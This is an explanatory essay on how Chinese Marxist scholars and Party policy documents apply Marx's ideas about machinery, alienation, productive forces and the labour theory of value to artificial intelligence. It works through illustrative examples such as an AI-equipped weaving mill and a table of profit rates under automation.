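# Marxist philosophy of technology in Chinese debates about AI

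## What do Chinese Marxists take from Marx when they write about AI?

Marxism is the official doctrine of the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese universities run schools of Marxism whose staff teach it to students of every subject. Those lecturers have written a great deal about artificial intelligence, as have Party theorists and a smaller number of independent leftists. Most of them hold that AI is a product of human labour and a force of production, as the steam engine was, and that whether it helps or harms people depends on the social system that uses it. Both ideas go back to Karl Marx (1818–1883), who was writing about the cotton mills of Victorian England. Chinese authors quote him closely, often by volume and page, and base much of their argument on a handful of passages.

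### The basic concepts

Historical materialism is the view that how a society produces its material life shapes its politics, law and ideas. Marx set it out in barely a page of the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). For Marx, productive forces are workers with their skills, the tools they use and the materials they work on. Relations of production concern who owns the means of production, who directs the work and who gets the product. In a cotton mill, the productive forces include the spinners, their know-how, the spinning machines and the raw cotton, while the relations of production include one man's ownership of the mill and his power to set the hours and sell the yarn.

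Marx thought that productive forces grow within existing relations of production until those relations hold them back, and then a period of revolution begins. He added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. A government that sees itself as socialist and thinks its economy is still catching up can take this second claim as a reason to develop the productive forces first, and therefore to favour AI by default.

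Living labour is work that people are doing now. Objectified labour, which Marx also called dead labour, is past human work embodied in a product or machine. A spinner minding a machine performs living labour, while the machine is the objectified labour of the engineers and foundrymen who built it. In Marx's theory only living labour creates new value, so a machine that can write and reason is an awkward case for the theory. Surplus value is the value workers create beyond the value of their wages. If a spinner works a twelve-hour shift and adds value equal to her pay in the first six hours, the mill owner gains the value she adds in the other six.

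Most of the confusion comes from another pair of terms, objectification and alienation. Objectification happens whenever people make things, because their effort ends up in an object outside them. Alienation happens when people's own products and activity confront them as a foreign power. A weaver objectifies her labour in the cloth she makes. She becomes alienated when the cloth belongs to the owner, who spends the proceeds on a loom that makes her redundant. In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx argued that objectification becomes alienation under particular economic conditions, above all when someone else owns the product.

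Marx then asked whose power the worker is facing, and answered that "only man himself can be this alien power over man", meaning that the hostile object has an owner behind it. In 1844 he was arguing about who collects the fruits of labour, against the idea that gods or nature could be the masters of work. He had no reason to consider an artefact that might pursue its own goals. An author who applies his sentence to AI as a general law therefore rules out in advance that the machine itself could be the problem.

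Marxists have confused alienation with objectification before. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukacs put alienation at the centre of *History and Class Consciousness* in 1923. In a 1967 preface, he admitted that he had treated alienation and objectification as identical, and called this a "fundamental and crude error". He pointed out that even speech objectifies thought, so objectification is not in itself something to abolish. The distinction matters in practice because alienation may have a social cure if it has a social cause, but not if everything people make alienates them. A language model condenses the writing of millions of people, which is objectification on an enormous scale, but on Lukacs's later view that alone does not make it alienating.

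### Machinery and its capitalist application

The passage that Chinese authors use most when they judge AI comes from Marx's argument with other economists about machinery and jobs. Economists such as James Mill and Nassau Senior held that machinery that puts people out of work also frees enough money to employ them again. Marx answered in *Capital Volume One* (1867) with the example of a carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on a hundred workers and another £3,000 on raw material. The owner dismisses fifty of the workers and spends their £1,500 in wages on machines. That money is now tied up in the machines, so none is freed to employ the fifty again, and the same £6,000 employs half as many people.

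In *Capital*, Marx sarcastically has "the bourgeois economist" contrast machinery considered alone with machinery in the service of capital. Considered alone, it shortens working hours, lightens labour, gives people a victory over nature and makes producers richer. In the service of capital, it lengthens hours, makes work more intense, subjects people to natural forces and makes producers paupers. Readers who see this list only in quotation can easily mistake it for Marx's own declaration.

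Marx does share the distinction between a machine and its use. A few lines earlier he grants that machinery "as such" does not cut workers off from their livelihood, and in the previous section he writes that it took English workers time and experience to stop smashing machines and start attacking the way their owners used them. He ridicules the economist for concluding that, because the harms come from the use, they are not real and anyone who complains of them must be an enemy of machines. Marx compares him to Bill Sykes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, who tells a jury that the knife is to blame for the cut throat and asks whether they mean to abolish knives.

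The passage offers little beyond a distinction between machinery and its capitalist application. Marx wrote it against economists who used that distinction to end the discussion. A writer who argues that AI's harms come from its capitalist application, and that a socialist country can therefore stop worrying about them, reaches a different conclusion from the economists but just as hastily.

The same chapter bears on whether a machine can be in charge. Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, had described the automatic factory both as many workers jointly tending a system of machines and as a vast automaton with the workers among its organs. Marx observed that the "subject" is the collective worker in the first description and the automaton in the second. He thought the first fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only its use by capital. In Chinese Marxist usage,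 a subject is a being that sets its own purposes and changes the world through social practice. Someone who learned the word from Marx's passage can explain a machine that seems to rule people as capital ruling them through it.

But Marx collected facts that are hard to reconcile with his distinction. He remarked that one could write quite a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts, and he put the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. The engineer James Nasmyth testified that the self-acting tools he brought in after the strikes of 1851 let him cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750. If someone designs a machine to break a strike, some of that purpose is built into the design and remains there when the machine changes owners.

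### The "Fragment on Machines"

The other favourite text is the "Fragment on Machines", a name later readers gave to a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. Marx begins with the hand tool, which a craftsman moves with his own skill. In an automatic factory the skill has passed to the machine, which is "itself the virtuoso", and the worker supervises it and guards against interruptions. The science that makes the machine run is not in the worker's head and acts on him "as an alien power". Marx also cautions, much as he does in *Capital*, that machinery is not the same thing as capital, and that although it suits capital so well, capitalist relations are not necessarily the best ones for using it.

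Further on in the *Grundrisse*, Marx makes an argument that readers of *Capital* would not expect. As industry grows, he writes, wealth comes to depend less on hours worked than on the state of science and its application. The worker becomes "watchman and regulator" and "steps to the side of the production process", like an operator in an oil refinery's control room who acts only when a reading goes wrong. Marx calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and their spread shows how far knowledge has become a direct force of production. He calls society's accumulated knowledge, once it works in this way, the general intellect.

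Marx argued that if output no longer depends on hours of labour, labour time cannot remain the measure of wealth, and production for exchange breaks down. In his account, capital causes this breakdown because it pushes labour time towards a minimum while labour time remains its measure of wealth. He expected that once workers took over the surplus they produce, wealth would be measured by disposable time, the hours each person has free for their own development.

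The Fragment's appeal to people writing about AI is easy to understand, but it is a draft and may not support a theory of AI on its own. Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that its main theme is fixed capital (money tied up in lasting equipment), that the general intellect appears nowhere else in Marx, and that the whole piece is out of step with the rest of his thought.

Chinese authors also disagree about what it implies. Wang Yaqi teaches at the School of Marxism of Shandong Second Medical University. In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* ("Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era"), Wang (2026) quotes Marx's line about the virtuoso machine with a soul of its own and comments that capital gave it this soul. Marx had placed the soul in "the mechanical laws acting through it". Wang's reading brings the line into line with *Capital*, where the power that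 a machine appears to have belongs to its owner.

Chen, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, reads the same line in nearly the opposite sense. Like Spence, Chen insists that Marx was writing about fixed capital and that these pages should not be read as pure philosophy of technology. But Chen also holds that the general intellect is itself "living" and active, that it does not belong exclusively to humans, and that it gains an existence independent of them in the automatic factory. Chen supports this with the phrase "value existing for itself", which describes capital in the *Grundrisse*, not knowledge. Chen then moves from the general intellect to artificial general intelligence, although "general" means something different in each. Marx meant knowledge that a society holds in common, while engineers mean a system that can handle many kinds of task. Chen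 connects the two by arguing that socially accumulated knowledge applies everywhere because it is social, but this is a claim about knowledge and leaves open what any particular machine can do.

Both authors are interpreting Marx, not simply reporting him. The Fragment allows for both a machine that extends the human brain and a machine that confronts people as a "mighty organism", and each reader has to decide which is the appearance and which is the reality.

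### The Soviet reading and the Western one

In *From Industrial Machines to Interpretive Machines*, Zhu and Gao date the split among Marx's followers over machinery to the 1920s and 1930s. Soviet textbook writers took Marx's aphorism that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist to mean that technology drives social change. They also concluded from his distinction between machinery and its capitalist application that technology is neutral, so socialism should change the owners and keep the machines. Soviet planners accordingly gave priority to large-scale machine industry and imported Taylorism, the American method of timing and standardising a worker's movements. Lenin had seen both a dark and a progressive side to big industry, but Zhu and Gao remark that a country that badly needed to restore production had reason to dwell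 on the progressive side.

Western Marxism is a loose name for philosophers, Lukacs among them, who took a darker view of technology. Their key concept was reification, in which relations between people come to look and act like relations between things. Lukacs described mechanised work as steadily removing the worker's individuality. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, of the Frankfurt School in Germany, went further and argued that in advanced industrial societies the machine had become an instrument of political control, and so could not be neutral. According to *Marxism, Critical Theory and Technology*, however, Western Marxists concentrated more on aesthetics and literary criticism than on the economy and technology.

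Better evidence that technology is not neutral came later, from American studies of the shop floor. Zhu and Gao recount David Noble's history of numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions instead of a machinist's hand. Noble found that the owners' wish to depend less on skilled machinists had shaped the design from the start, though the engineers may not have noticed. His case supports the same point as Marx's example of the strike-breaking mule, but with archival evidence. If owners' aims shape a machine's design, a change of ownership might leave its worst features in place.

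Zhu and Gao treat AI as a continuation of the history of machinery, drawing on the British writer Larry Lohmann, who prefers the term "interpretive machines". Lohmann argues that a translation program does to the skill of interpreting what the spinning frame did to manual skill. It isolates fragments of what people do and repeats them at speed, and it still depends on a continuing supply of human work, much of it unpaid. Zhu and Gao conclude that the logic of capital is the same for the interpretive machine as it was for the industrial one.

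Chinese Marxists first inherited the Soviet reading of Marx. According to an essay on the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese theory website, the Soviet textbook system held "undisputed sway" before the market reforms of 1978, and Chinese theorists studied Western Marxism mainly as bourgeois ideology. *The Chinese Reception of Western Marxism* (Boer, 2023) surveys forty years of Chinese research on Western Marxism and describes a shift from wariness to confidence. Crude determinism has meanwhile lost its standing. An essay on productive forces, on the same website, criticises the idea that science and technology alone decide everything, and attributes it to contemporary Western scholars.

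Only the verdict of the Soviet reading remains, and Wang's article combines it with Western criticism of technology. She writes that the machine system is not a neutral tool and that it carries social relations within it, and she quotes Marcuse. A Frankfurt philosopher could accept all of this. A few paragraphs later she argues that the crux lies outside technology, in whether people can build a reasonable social system around it, and she finishes with the structural advantages of socialism with Chinese characteristics. Yan, in *Technology in General and Historical Modes*, describes one pole of the Marxist tradition as the belief that socialism will inevitably remove the distortions capitalism imposes on technology. Wang arrives at that belief through Western theory. One article cannot represent a literature of thousands, but the combination makes sense for a scholar who has read the critics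 of technology and works in a country whose government wants more technology.

### Kinds of text, and what they reveal about belief

What we can conclude about Chinese Marxists' beliefs from their writing depends heavily on where it appeared. Leaders' speeches carry the most authority. Chen's essay opens with Xi Jinping's remarks on self-reliance and the healthy and orderly development of AI, made to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. A speech like that sets policy and vocabulary. Officials draft such texts and other officials have to act on them, so they are strong evidence of what the Party wants done but poor evidence of what Xi privately expects AI to become.

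*Qiushi* is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, and *Red Flag Manuscripts* comes from the same publishing house. Their editors select for political soundness, so an article in either journal is a good guide to what the leadership will tolerate or wants to promote. It is a weaker guide to what its author thinks, because it may have been commissioned. Some *Qiushi* commentaries have no single author and state an institutional position. The journal's editors sign these Qiu Shi (秋石), a pen name that sounds like the journal's title. A warning about AI in either journal deserves attention because an editor approved its publication.

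Scholars write at greater length, and with footnotes, in academic journals such as *Studies on Marxism* and *Social Sciences in China*, both from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and in dozens of university journals like the one that carried Wang's article. The most political sentences in these articles tend to come at the beginning and end. An opening quotation from Xi and a closing tribute to the Chinese system are easy to add and may help with editors and grant committees, but plenty of people sincerely believe what they are also expected to write, so these sentences are weak evidence of conviction either way. The arguments in the middle of an article are far better evidence of what a scholar thinks. Nothing in Xi's remarks obliged Chen to argue, for example, that the general intellect can become independent of human beings.

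A lecturer who suspected that state ownership makes no difference to the dangers of AI would struggle to publish that view in these journals, so its absence does not prove that nobody has considered it. A smaller difficulty is that some of the articles circulate abroad in unofficial English translations. The translation of Chen's article has "general intelligence" in the title and "general intellect" in the text, so an argument that rests on a single word needs to be based on the Chinese original.

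Independent left-wing writers, many of them Maoists or labour activists, publish on websites and social media. They have less to gain from using official phrases, and they can use Marx's account of the factory to criticise Chinese employers more openly than academics do. Censors still set limits, and writers know that their posts may be removed. Many use pen names to protect themselves. This makes it easier to be candid, but it also hides whether the author is a delivery rider, a graduate student or a retired official, and whether five essays come from five people or one. Such texts are therefore good evidence that a position exists in China, but not of how many people hold it.

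## What are "new quality productive forces", and where does AI fit?

"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi Jinping's term for advanced productive forces driven by technological breakthroughs, and AI has become a favourite example. The English phrase is awkward because *zhi* (质) means quality in the philosophical sense of what kind of thing something is. The term describes forces that are new in kind and has little to do with how well goods are made. CSIS, an American think tank, comes closer with "qualitative" in its translation, *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*.

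### From Deng's formula to the Five-Year Plan

Deng Xiaoping, who began China's market reforms, told a national science conference in March 1978 that science and technology are productive forces, citing Marx. The Cultural Revolution had ended less than two years before, and many scientists had spent it in disgrace as members of the wrong class. If science is a productive force, scientists are workers, and the Party had a Marxist reason to send them back to their laboratories. In 1988 Deng went further and called science and technology the primary productive force. Yin Hejun, writing as minister of science and technology, credits this formula to the Party as a whole and presents Xi's term "new quality productive forces" as the next step.

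Xi first used the term in September 2023, on a visit to Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province of ageing heavy industry. He told officials there to pool scientific resources, build up emerging and future industries, and speed up the formation of new quality productive forces, according to a report quoted in Zhang Jinming's *论人工智能时代新质生产力对当代资本主义生产关系的消解与重塑* (2025), an article on how these forces might dissolve and remake capitalist relations of production. He repeated the call at the Party's economic conference in December and explained the term at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024. CSIS treats the choice of topic for these sessions as an important signal of the leadership's priorities.

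Xi's published speech mentions disruptive technologies and the digital economy, but not AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, named AI explicitly in August 2025. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) told every ministry and province to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It promised "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and profound changes in the relations of production. Its numerical targets concern adoption. Smart devices and AI agents should reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

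The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026), which runs to 2030, names new quality productive forces in the title of its part on scientific self-reliance and places "AI Plus" in the part on digital technology. It again refers to the revolutionary leap, but pairs it with deep changes in 生产方式, which can mean either Marx's mode of production or simply the way a factory makes things. This vaguer phrase does not commit anyone to changing ownership.

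### Xi's definition

In *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024), the official English text of his speech, Xi defines the term as "productivity in an advanced form that has superseded the traditional economic growth pattern". He names three triggers: revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating the factors of production, and a deep transformation of industry. Factors of production are the inputs that production needs, and Xi lists labour, knowledge, technology, management, capital and data. A breakthrough might be a large language model, a new allocation might be a law that lets hospitals license their records to drug companies, and a transformation might be a steelworks that moves from construction bars to aircraft alloys.

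Only the first trigger requires a new technology. The third, industrial upgrading, is also a result of new quality productive forces, since Xi says later in the speech that applying science in production will transform and upgrade industries. Causes and effects can reinforce each other, but the definition makes it hard for an official to decide whether the upgraded steelworks produced new quality productive forces, came from them or is one of them.

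The substance of the definition is a leap in workers, in the means of labour, in the objects of labour and in how the three combine. This is Marx's own list of what any labour process needs, from *Capital*. (The official English has "subjects of labor" for the materials people work on, which has nothing to do with the subject who sets purposes.)

Xi's final element is total factor productivity. In the Chinese text, which *People's Daily* (2024) summarised, a large rise in it is the "core hallmark" (核心标志) of the new forces. The English translators dropped the hallmark and made the rise one more thing to achieve. Xi does not define the measure, which comes from mainstream growth economics. It is the part of growth in output that growth in labour and capital cannot account for:

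growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The measure rises when the same people and machines produce more, but barely changes when output grows because a firm has bought more machines or hired more people.

### A weaving mill with AI

Suppose inspectors at a cotton weaving mill check the cloth for flaws by eye. The owners then fit cameras to the looms and train a model to spot faults in the weave and slow the loom before the yarn snaps.

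The workers change first, as the mill needs fewer inspectors and some of those who stay learn to check and correct the model's judgements. The means of labour change too, because a loom that ran at a fixed speed now adjusts itself. The objects of labour now include data as well as yarn, since staff clean and label millions of images and use them for training. The combination of these three improves when managers reorganise the work around the model, for instance by servicing each loom when its fault rate rises instead of on a fixed date.

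Suppose capital receives 40% of the mill's income and labour 60%, and over a year output rises by 6%, capital rises by 10% and hours worked fall by 5%. Total factor productivity grows by 6 − 4 + 3, or 5%. Output per hour rises by nearly 12%, mostly because each remaining worker has more equipment and the equipment works better. But if the managers buy the same cameras and still have inspectors check every roll by hand, output might rise by only 1% with no change in hours. Total factor productivity then falls by 3%, although the mill has just as much AI. Chinese officials evidently want model factories like the first example. The follow-up plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* in CSET's English translation, includes a commitment to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

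Data is the least familiar item in the mill. Lan Yang (2026), in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among the non-material objects of labour that AI helps to create. Zhang Jianyun (2025), in *The Core and Characteristics of the New Round of Technological Revolution*, treats data as the core of the whole technological system, and compares it to rice and AI to the pots and pans. Rice and yarn are used up in cooking and weaving, but Zhang Jinming points out that data does not wear out with use and can even gain in value. The mill could therefore use the same images to train many models.

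Marxists can easily accommodate this, because Marx held that whether a thing counts as raw material or as an instrument depends on its place in the labour process. The images are an object of labour while a technician labels them, and they become part of the means of labour once training has condensed them into a model that runs the loom. A harder question, which concerns relations of production, is whether the images belong to the mill, to the firm that built the cameras or to the inspectors whose corrections made them useful.

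### What has to change along with the productive forces

Xi told the Politburo that relations of production "must be in keeping with the development of the productive forces". In Marx's 1859 preface, a mismatch between the two ends in revolution. Xi instead calls for reforms that a liberal economist could accept: a better market system, freer movement of capital and data, and pay that reflects the market value of knowledge and talent. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, likewise promises "to better adapt the relations of production to the productive forces".

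In *New Production Relations Driven by New Quality Productive Forces*, Liu Zhibiao argues that intelligent machines may concentrate ownership, because they need enormous upfront investment that generally only the state or large business groups can afford. Early entrants can gain a near-monopoly, and a few people with rare skills can claim a large share of the profit. Liu also expects knowledge and data to matter more relative to physical capital, and hierarchies inside firms to flatten. But he thinks wealth will still be more concentrated than it was in the internet era unless the new technology is truly decentralised, and he proposes market reform as the remedy.

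Zhang Jinming, who teaches at Shandong University's School of Marxism, starts from the same principle and argues that AI sharpens the contradiction Marx saw in capitalism between social production and private appropriation. Production with AI becomes more social because it draws on data and knowledge from a great many people, but under capitalism its ownership stays private. Capitalists can adjust, as they have before, but Zhang thinks they are running out of room to do so, because monopolising AI takes heavy investment that is slow to pay back. A socialist state, by contrast, can use capital as one factor among others and keep it within limits. Zhang therefore expects new quality productive forces to help dissolve capitalist relations of production and build new ones.

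Wang Ke, then a doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued in *人工智能在实现“两个必然”中的作用及启示* ("The Role of AI in Realising the 'Two Inevitabilities'", 2021) that changes driven by AI should go as far as completely overturning capitalist relations. The two inevitabilities, from the *Communist Manifesto*, are the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat. Wang made this argument two years before Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces" in Heilongjiang, so the term names an existing argument without adding a premise to it.

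Zhang's prediction depends on slow returns, but he gives no figures for them. Marx also wrote in his preface that no social order disappears while it still has room for new productive forces, which counts against the prediction. In *人类智能文明新形态* ("A New Form of Human Intelligent Civilisation"), Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025) concede that capitalism has a head start in AI, though they believe AI has more room to develop under socialism. If capitalist firms can still produce a technology this powerful, capitalist relations of production are hardly holding it back yet.

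The work of Ma Yongjun, a Marxist philosopher at Fudan University, raises another difficulty. *新质生产力与马克思主义生产力理论* ("New Quality Productive Forces and Marxist Productivity Theory", 2024) argues that the term refers only to the productive forces of Chinese socialism in its present stage and should not be applied elsewhere. On this reading, an AI company in California has no new quality productive forces, so they cannot be straining capitalist relations from within and could only compete from outside. Zhang needs a broader meaning to claim that the new forces contradict capitalist relations, yet he relies on a narrower one when he credits them with fair distribution and shared prosperity, which are goals of Chinese policy and not properties of a technology.

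### Lan Yang's two scales

Lan proposes judging AI on two scales taken from Marx, and a technology has to do well on both. The material scale measures whether AI improves the productive forces, meaning workers, tools, materials and the way they combine. The scale of human relations measures whether AI gives people more freedom of choice and helps them develop in a free and well-rounded way. Marx thought a technology could do well on one scale and badly on the other. In Lan's account, this happens under private ownership, when the hours a machine saves become extra profit instead of free time.

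The imaginary mill shows why both scales are useful. It does well on the first if total factor productivity rises by 5%. The second concerns what happened to the hours. With the same productivity figures, the remaining workers might have shorter shifts and more interesting work, or a camera might time their every movement while their former colleagues look for jobs.

Lan explains why the second scale matters, but he proposes no indicator for free development, not even a crude one such as average working hours or the right to refuse monitoring. He also expects the result to depend on the social system, with AI and human development moving in the same direction under socialism. A mill could then pass because it is in China, even if nobody consulted its weavers.

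### Theory or policy label?

Examples of the term used as a label are easy to find. Chongqing's municipal government (2026) promises in its AI development plan for 2026–2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*, to foster new quality productive forces in line with local conditions. It also aims for core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and the same 90% adoption rate as the State Council. Deleting the phrase would not change the plan's substance. *新质生产力与高质量发展* ("New Quality Productive Forces and High-Quality Development"), by Liu Zhen and Zhou Yunfan (2024) of Tsinghua University's School of Marxism, describes developing the new forces as a crucial measure against foreign technological blockades, which is a reason that would apply equally to a country with no interest in Marx.

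Defenders deny that practical use counts against a theory. Zhang Laiming (2024), deputy head of the State Council's Development Research Center, writes in *聚焦推动高质量发展 加快发展新质生产力* ("Focusing on High-Quality Development and Accelerating New Quality Productive Forces") that theory comes from practice and guides it, which he calls a basic Marxist view. On his account, Chinese industry had already changed, and Xi summed up the change so that others could act on it. An outside commentary, *New Quality Development Theory* (2024), also takes the idea seriously as a development in Party theory that broadens the notion of production beyond the economic growth of the reform era.

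Zhang Laiming is right that a concept can be useful to officials and still be true. But the definition does not exclude much. Nobody has stated how large a rise in productivity makes a productive force new in kind, or what evidence would show that an industry lacks the new quality. Xi told the Politburo that the Party still needed "to conceptualize new quality productive forces and develop theoretical models". If we take him at his word, he was naming a research subject and assigning it to his officials. Marx's claim about productive forces and relations of production is a theory in the ordinary sense, because it is a claim about what causes what. The slogan is based on that claim but has so far added little to it.

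### Is it technological determinism?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. Xi comes near it when he calls productive forces "the final cause of all social and political changes". This closely echoes Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that the final causes lie in changes in the modes of production and exchange. Engels's phrase covers social arrangements as well as machines and skills, so by naming only the productive forces, Xi gives technology a larger causal role.

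Marxists can reply that productive forces include workers and their knowledge, so machines alone are never the final cause. Lan adds that there is no "pure" technology, because relations of production influence the direction, scope and speed of its development, and that technology does not automatically benefit people. Xi's programme fits this reply, because he wants the state to plan research, reform universities and steer investment, which would make little sense if society could not influence how technology develops.

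That rules out the crude version of determinism, but the word "must" still implies a milder one. If relations of production have to keep up with productive forces, a society can manage a new technology well or badly, but it has no obvious basis for rejecting one. Lan's second scale could provide that basis if anyone used it to reject a profitable system.

Zhang Jinming does lapse into the crude version. He writes that AI's technical character prevents it from directly serving a particular class or capital, and means it must contain the conditions for fair distribution, because it rests on data and knowledge pooled from many people. Yet in the same article he warns of data monopolies and says that under private ownership AI can free workers only to a limited extent. Liu Zhibiao's prediction of concentrated wealth fits these warnings far better than the claim about fair distribution.

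Determinism can also be pessimistic. In *马克思考察技术双重性的两条路径* ("Two Paths by Which Marx Examined the Duality of Technology"), Dai Maotang and Zhang Xiaoyan (2025) argue that AI helps people in every part of life and by the same means takes possession of their lives and makes them dispensable, so it is no longer a double-edged sword whose harm comes from misuse. They think this tension is inherent in technology and even drives it forward. If they are right, Lan's remedy of a better social system cannot remove it.

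### A neoclassical yardstick

Total factor productivity is an odd hallmark for a Marxist concept. To calculate it, economists usually weight labour and capital by their shares of income, assuming that competitive markets pay each factor what it contributes. Marx thought profit comes from unpaid labour, so for him capital's share of income is what owners manage to take.

Zhang Jinming tries to give total factor productivity a Marxist meaning. He argues that a rise in it involves both the efficiency of production that capitalists care about and the effectiveness of the workers themselves. He admits that China trails Western countries in efficiency, but claims that it is clearly ahead in workers' effectiveness because socialism inspires enthusiasm and dedication. Statisticians do not measure total factor productivity this way, and Zhang does not explain how they could. Ma similarly criticises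 colleagues who reduce productive forces to labour productivity and forget people's own development and their social relations.

A better, more modest defence starts from Marx's distinction between the useful things that labour makes and their value. Total factor productivity is a rough measure of the first, so a Marxist can use it as a sign that something has changed without accepting the theory of income behind the weights. But it also rises when farmers move into factories or when a recovery puts idle machines back to work, and neither involves a new kind of productive force.

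The planners rely on total factor productivity less than Xi's definition would suggest. In the Five-Year Plan, they want it to rise "steadily" but set no numerical target. Their table of main indicators instead includes labour productivity, which should grow faster than GDP. In 2025 labour productivity grew by 6.1% and GDP by 5%, which implies that the number of people working fell by about 1%. With a shrinking workforce, China could meet this target even if total factor productivity did not grow.

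On 13 November 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a commentary titled *人工智能技术潜力不会自动转化为生产率增长* ("AI's Technical Potential Does Not Automatically Turn into Productivity Growth"), based on an article by the Peking University economist Yang Rudai. The commentary agrees that AI is the direction in which new quality productive forces are developing, but argues that technology only sets the upper limit on growth. It recalls that computers spread for years before productivity statistics showed much benefit, and attributes the delay to the time it takes to reorganise work and make the other investments a new technology needs.

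They follow the gains through three levels. At the level of the task, AI helps someone do a job faster. At the level of the firm, which is a chain of tasks, AI brings little gain until the firm changes its processes, staff and management. Productivity may even stall at first, because the firm pays for hardware and models before it sees the benefits. The mill that bought cameras and kept every inspector is stuck at this stage. At the level of the whole economy, efficient firms can expand only if labour and capital can move to them freely and weak firms can close. Someone also has to buy the extra output, and the writers warn of possible "jobless growth" if AI removes more work than it creates.

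The reasoning, including the production function, comes almost entirely from mainstream economics and does not mention Marx. It still supports the Marxist claim that institutions decide what a technology achieves, and does so more persuasively than Zhang Jinming's article, because each step identifies a possible failure that a researcher could check for. It also exposes a weakness in the "AI Plus" targets, which count how widely people use AI, so even the badly run mill would help to meet them.

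## Can AI create value if only human labour does?

In Marx's economics, a machine, however advanced, adds no more value to its products than it gained from the labour that built it. This follows from the labour theory of value, which Marx took from Adam Smith and David Ricardo and reworked. He distinguished a product's use value, what it is good for, from its value, which regulates what it exchanges for. The value of a roll of cloth is the labour time a society needs to make one with normal equipment and average skill, so a slow weaver's cloth is worth no more than anyone else's.

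In Marx's theory, a loom that took 10,000 hours to build and lasts for 10,000 rolls of cloth passes one hour of value to each roll. The weaver adds new value, and all profit comes from the surplus value left after her wages. A factory with no workers should then produce no surplus value, yet companies build such factories because they expect to make more money.

### Why automation pays the first firm

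Suppose machines and materials transfer 60 units of value to a product. Workers add another 40, of which they receive 20 as wages and the owner keeps 20 as surplus value. The product's value is 100, and the owner, who spent 80, makes a 25% profit.

One firm now brings in AI and cuts its wage bill to 5. The example assumes that the AI costs no more than the equipment it replaces, so the firm's total costs fall to 65. The going price still depends on how most firms work, so the firm sells at 100 and makes a profit of 35, or 54% of its costs. Its competitors have to automate too or close. Once they have all automated, workers add only 10 to the value of each product, half of which covers their wages, and the product's value drops to 70. Each firm then makes a profit of 5 on costs of 65, or 7.7%.

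| Situation | Transferred value | Wages | Price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has automated | 60 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| One firm has automated | 60 | 5 | 100 | 35 | 54% |
| Every firm has automated | 60 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 7.7% |
| Every firm has dismissed its last workers | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% |

After general automation, the industry has to sell four times as many products to make the same total profit. If the firms then dismiss their last workers, production adds no new value, and each product is worth only the 60 in materials and machinery that went into it. That 60 comes from the past labour of miners and machine builders, and it also shrinks if their employers automate.

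Automating made sense for each owner, who either gained by it or would have lost by refusing. Marx would expect the first factories to automate to do very well, so a profitable unstaffed factory is not evidence against him. But his theory rules out continued profits in an economy made up entirely of such factories.

### The labour behind the machine

Wang Shuixing of Jiangxi Normal University writes in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("AI Examined through Marx's Labour Theory of Value", 2021) that to accept that AI can completely replace human labour is to deny the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. The paper, published before ChatGPT existed, opens with a 2020 ruling by a Shenzhen court that an article generated by a Tencent program counted as a work under copyright law. Wang replies that the ruling recognises the rights of the program's owner but does not make the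 program a source of value.

Wang argues that AI only transfers its own value to its products as it wears out or becomes obsolete. People supply its purposes and its data. Wang uses the saying that there is as much intelligence as there is human work, a pun on 人工, which means "artificial" in the Chinese term for AI but also means human work. No factory is truly unstaffed, because even an empty factory floor depends on engineers in a control centre and a research department.

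This is a fair description of many automated factories, and it explains why the case in the last row of the table is hard to find in practice. But owners still face the case in the row above, because replacing two hundred inspectors with a dozen engineers leaves far less living labour in each product, unless an hour of engineering counts as many hours of inspection.

Yu Tianyu (2025) of Jilin University, in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Updating Marx's Labour Theory of Value in the Face of AI"), counts research and development as complex labour of growing importance. Marx wrote that a small amount of complex labour equals a larger amount of simple labour, so on this view a few engineers can create as much value as many less skilled workers. But it is hard to say how many simple workers one engineer equals. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk complained in 1896 that Marx took the ratio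 from the market, where skilled work sells for more, and so used prices to explain prices. If one engineer can count as twenty inspectors or as forty, a fall in the number of workers can't show that the value they create has fallen.

Yu sets out the opposing case before answering it. If a firm has no workers and still ends up with more money than it spent, it may have sold its goods for more than they were worth, which breaks Marx's rule that goods exchange for others of equal value. Otherwise, the AI must have created surplus value itself. The owner would then be exploiting the AI, but the AI is part of the owner's capital, so capital would be exploiting part of itself, which Yu considers absurd.

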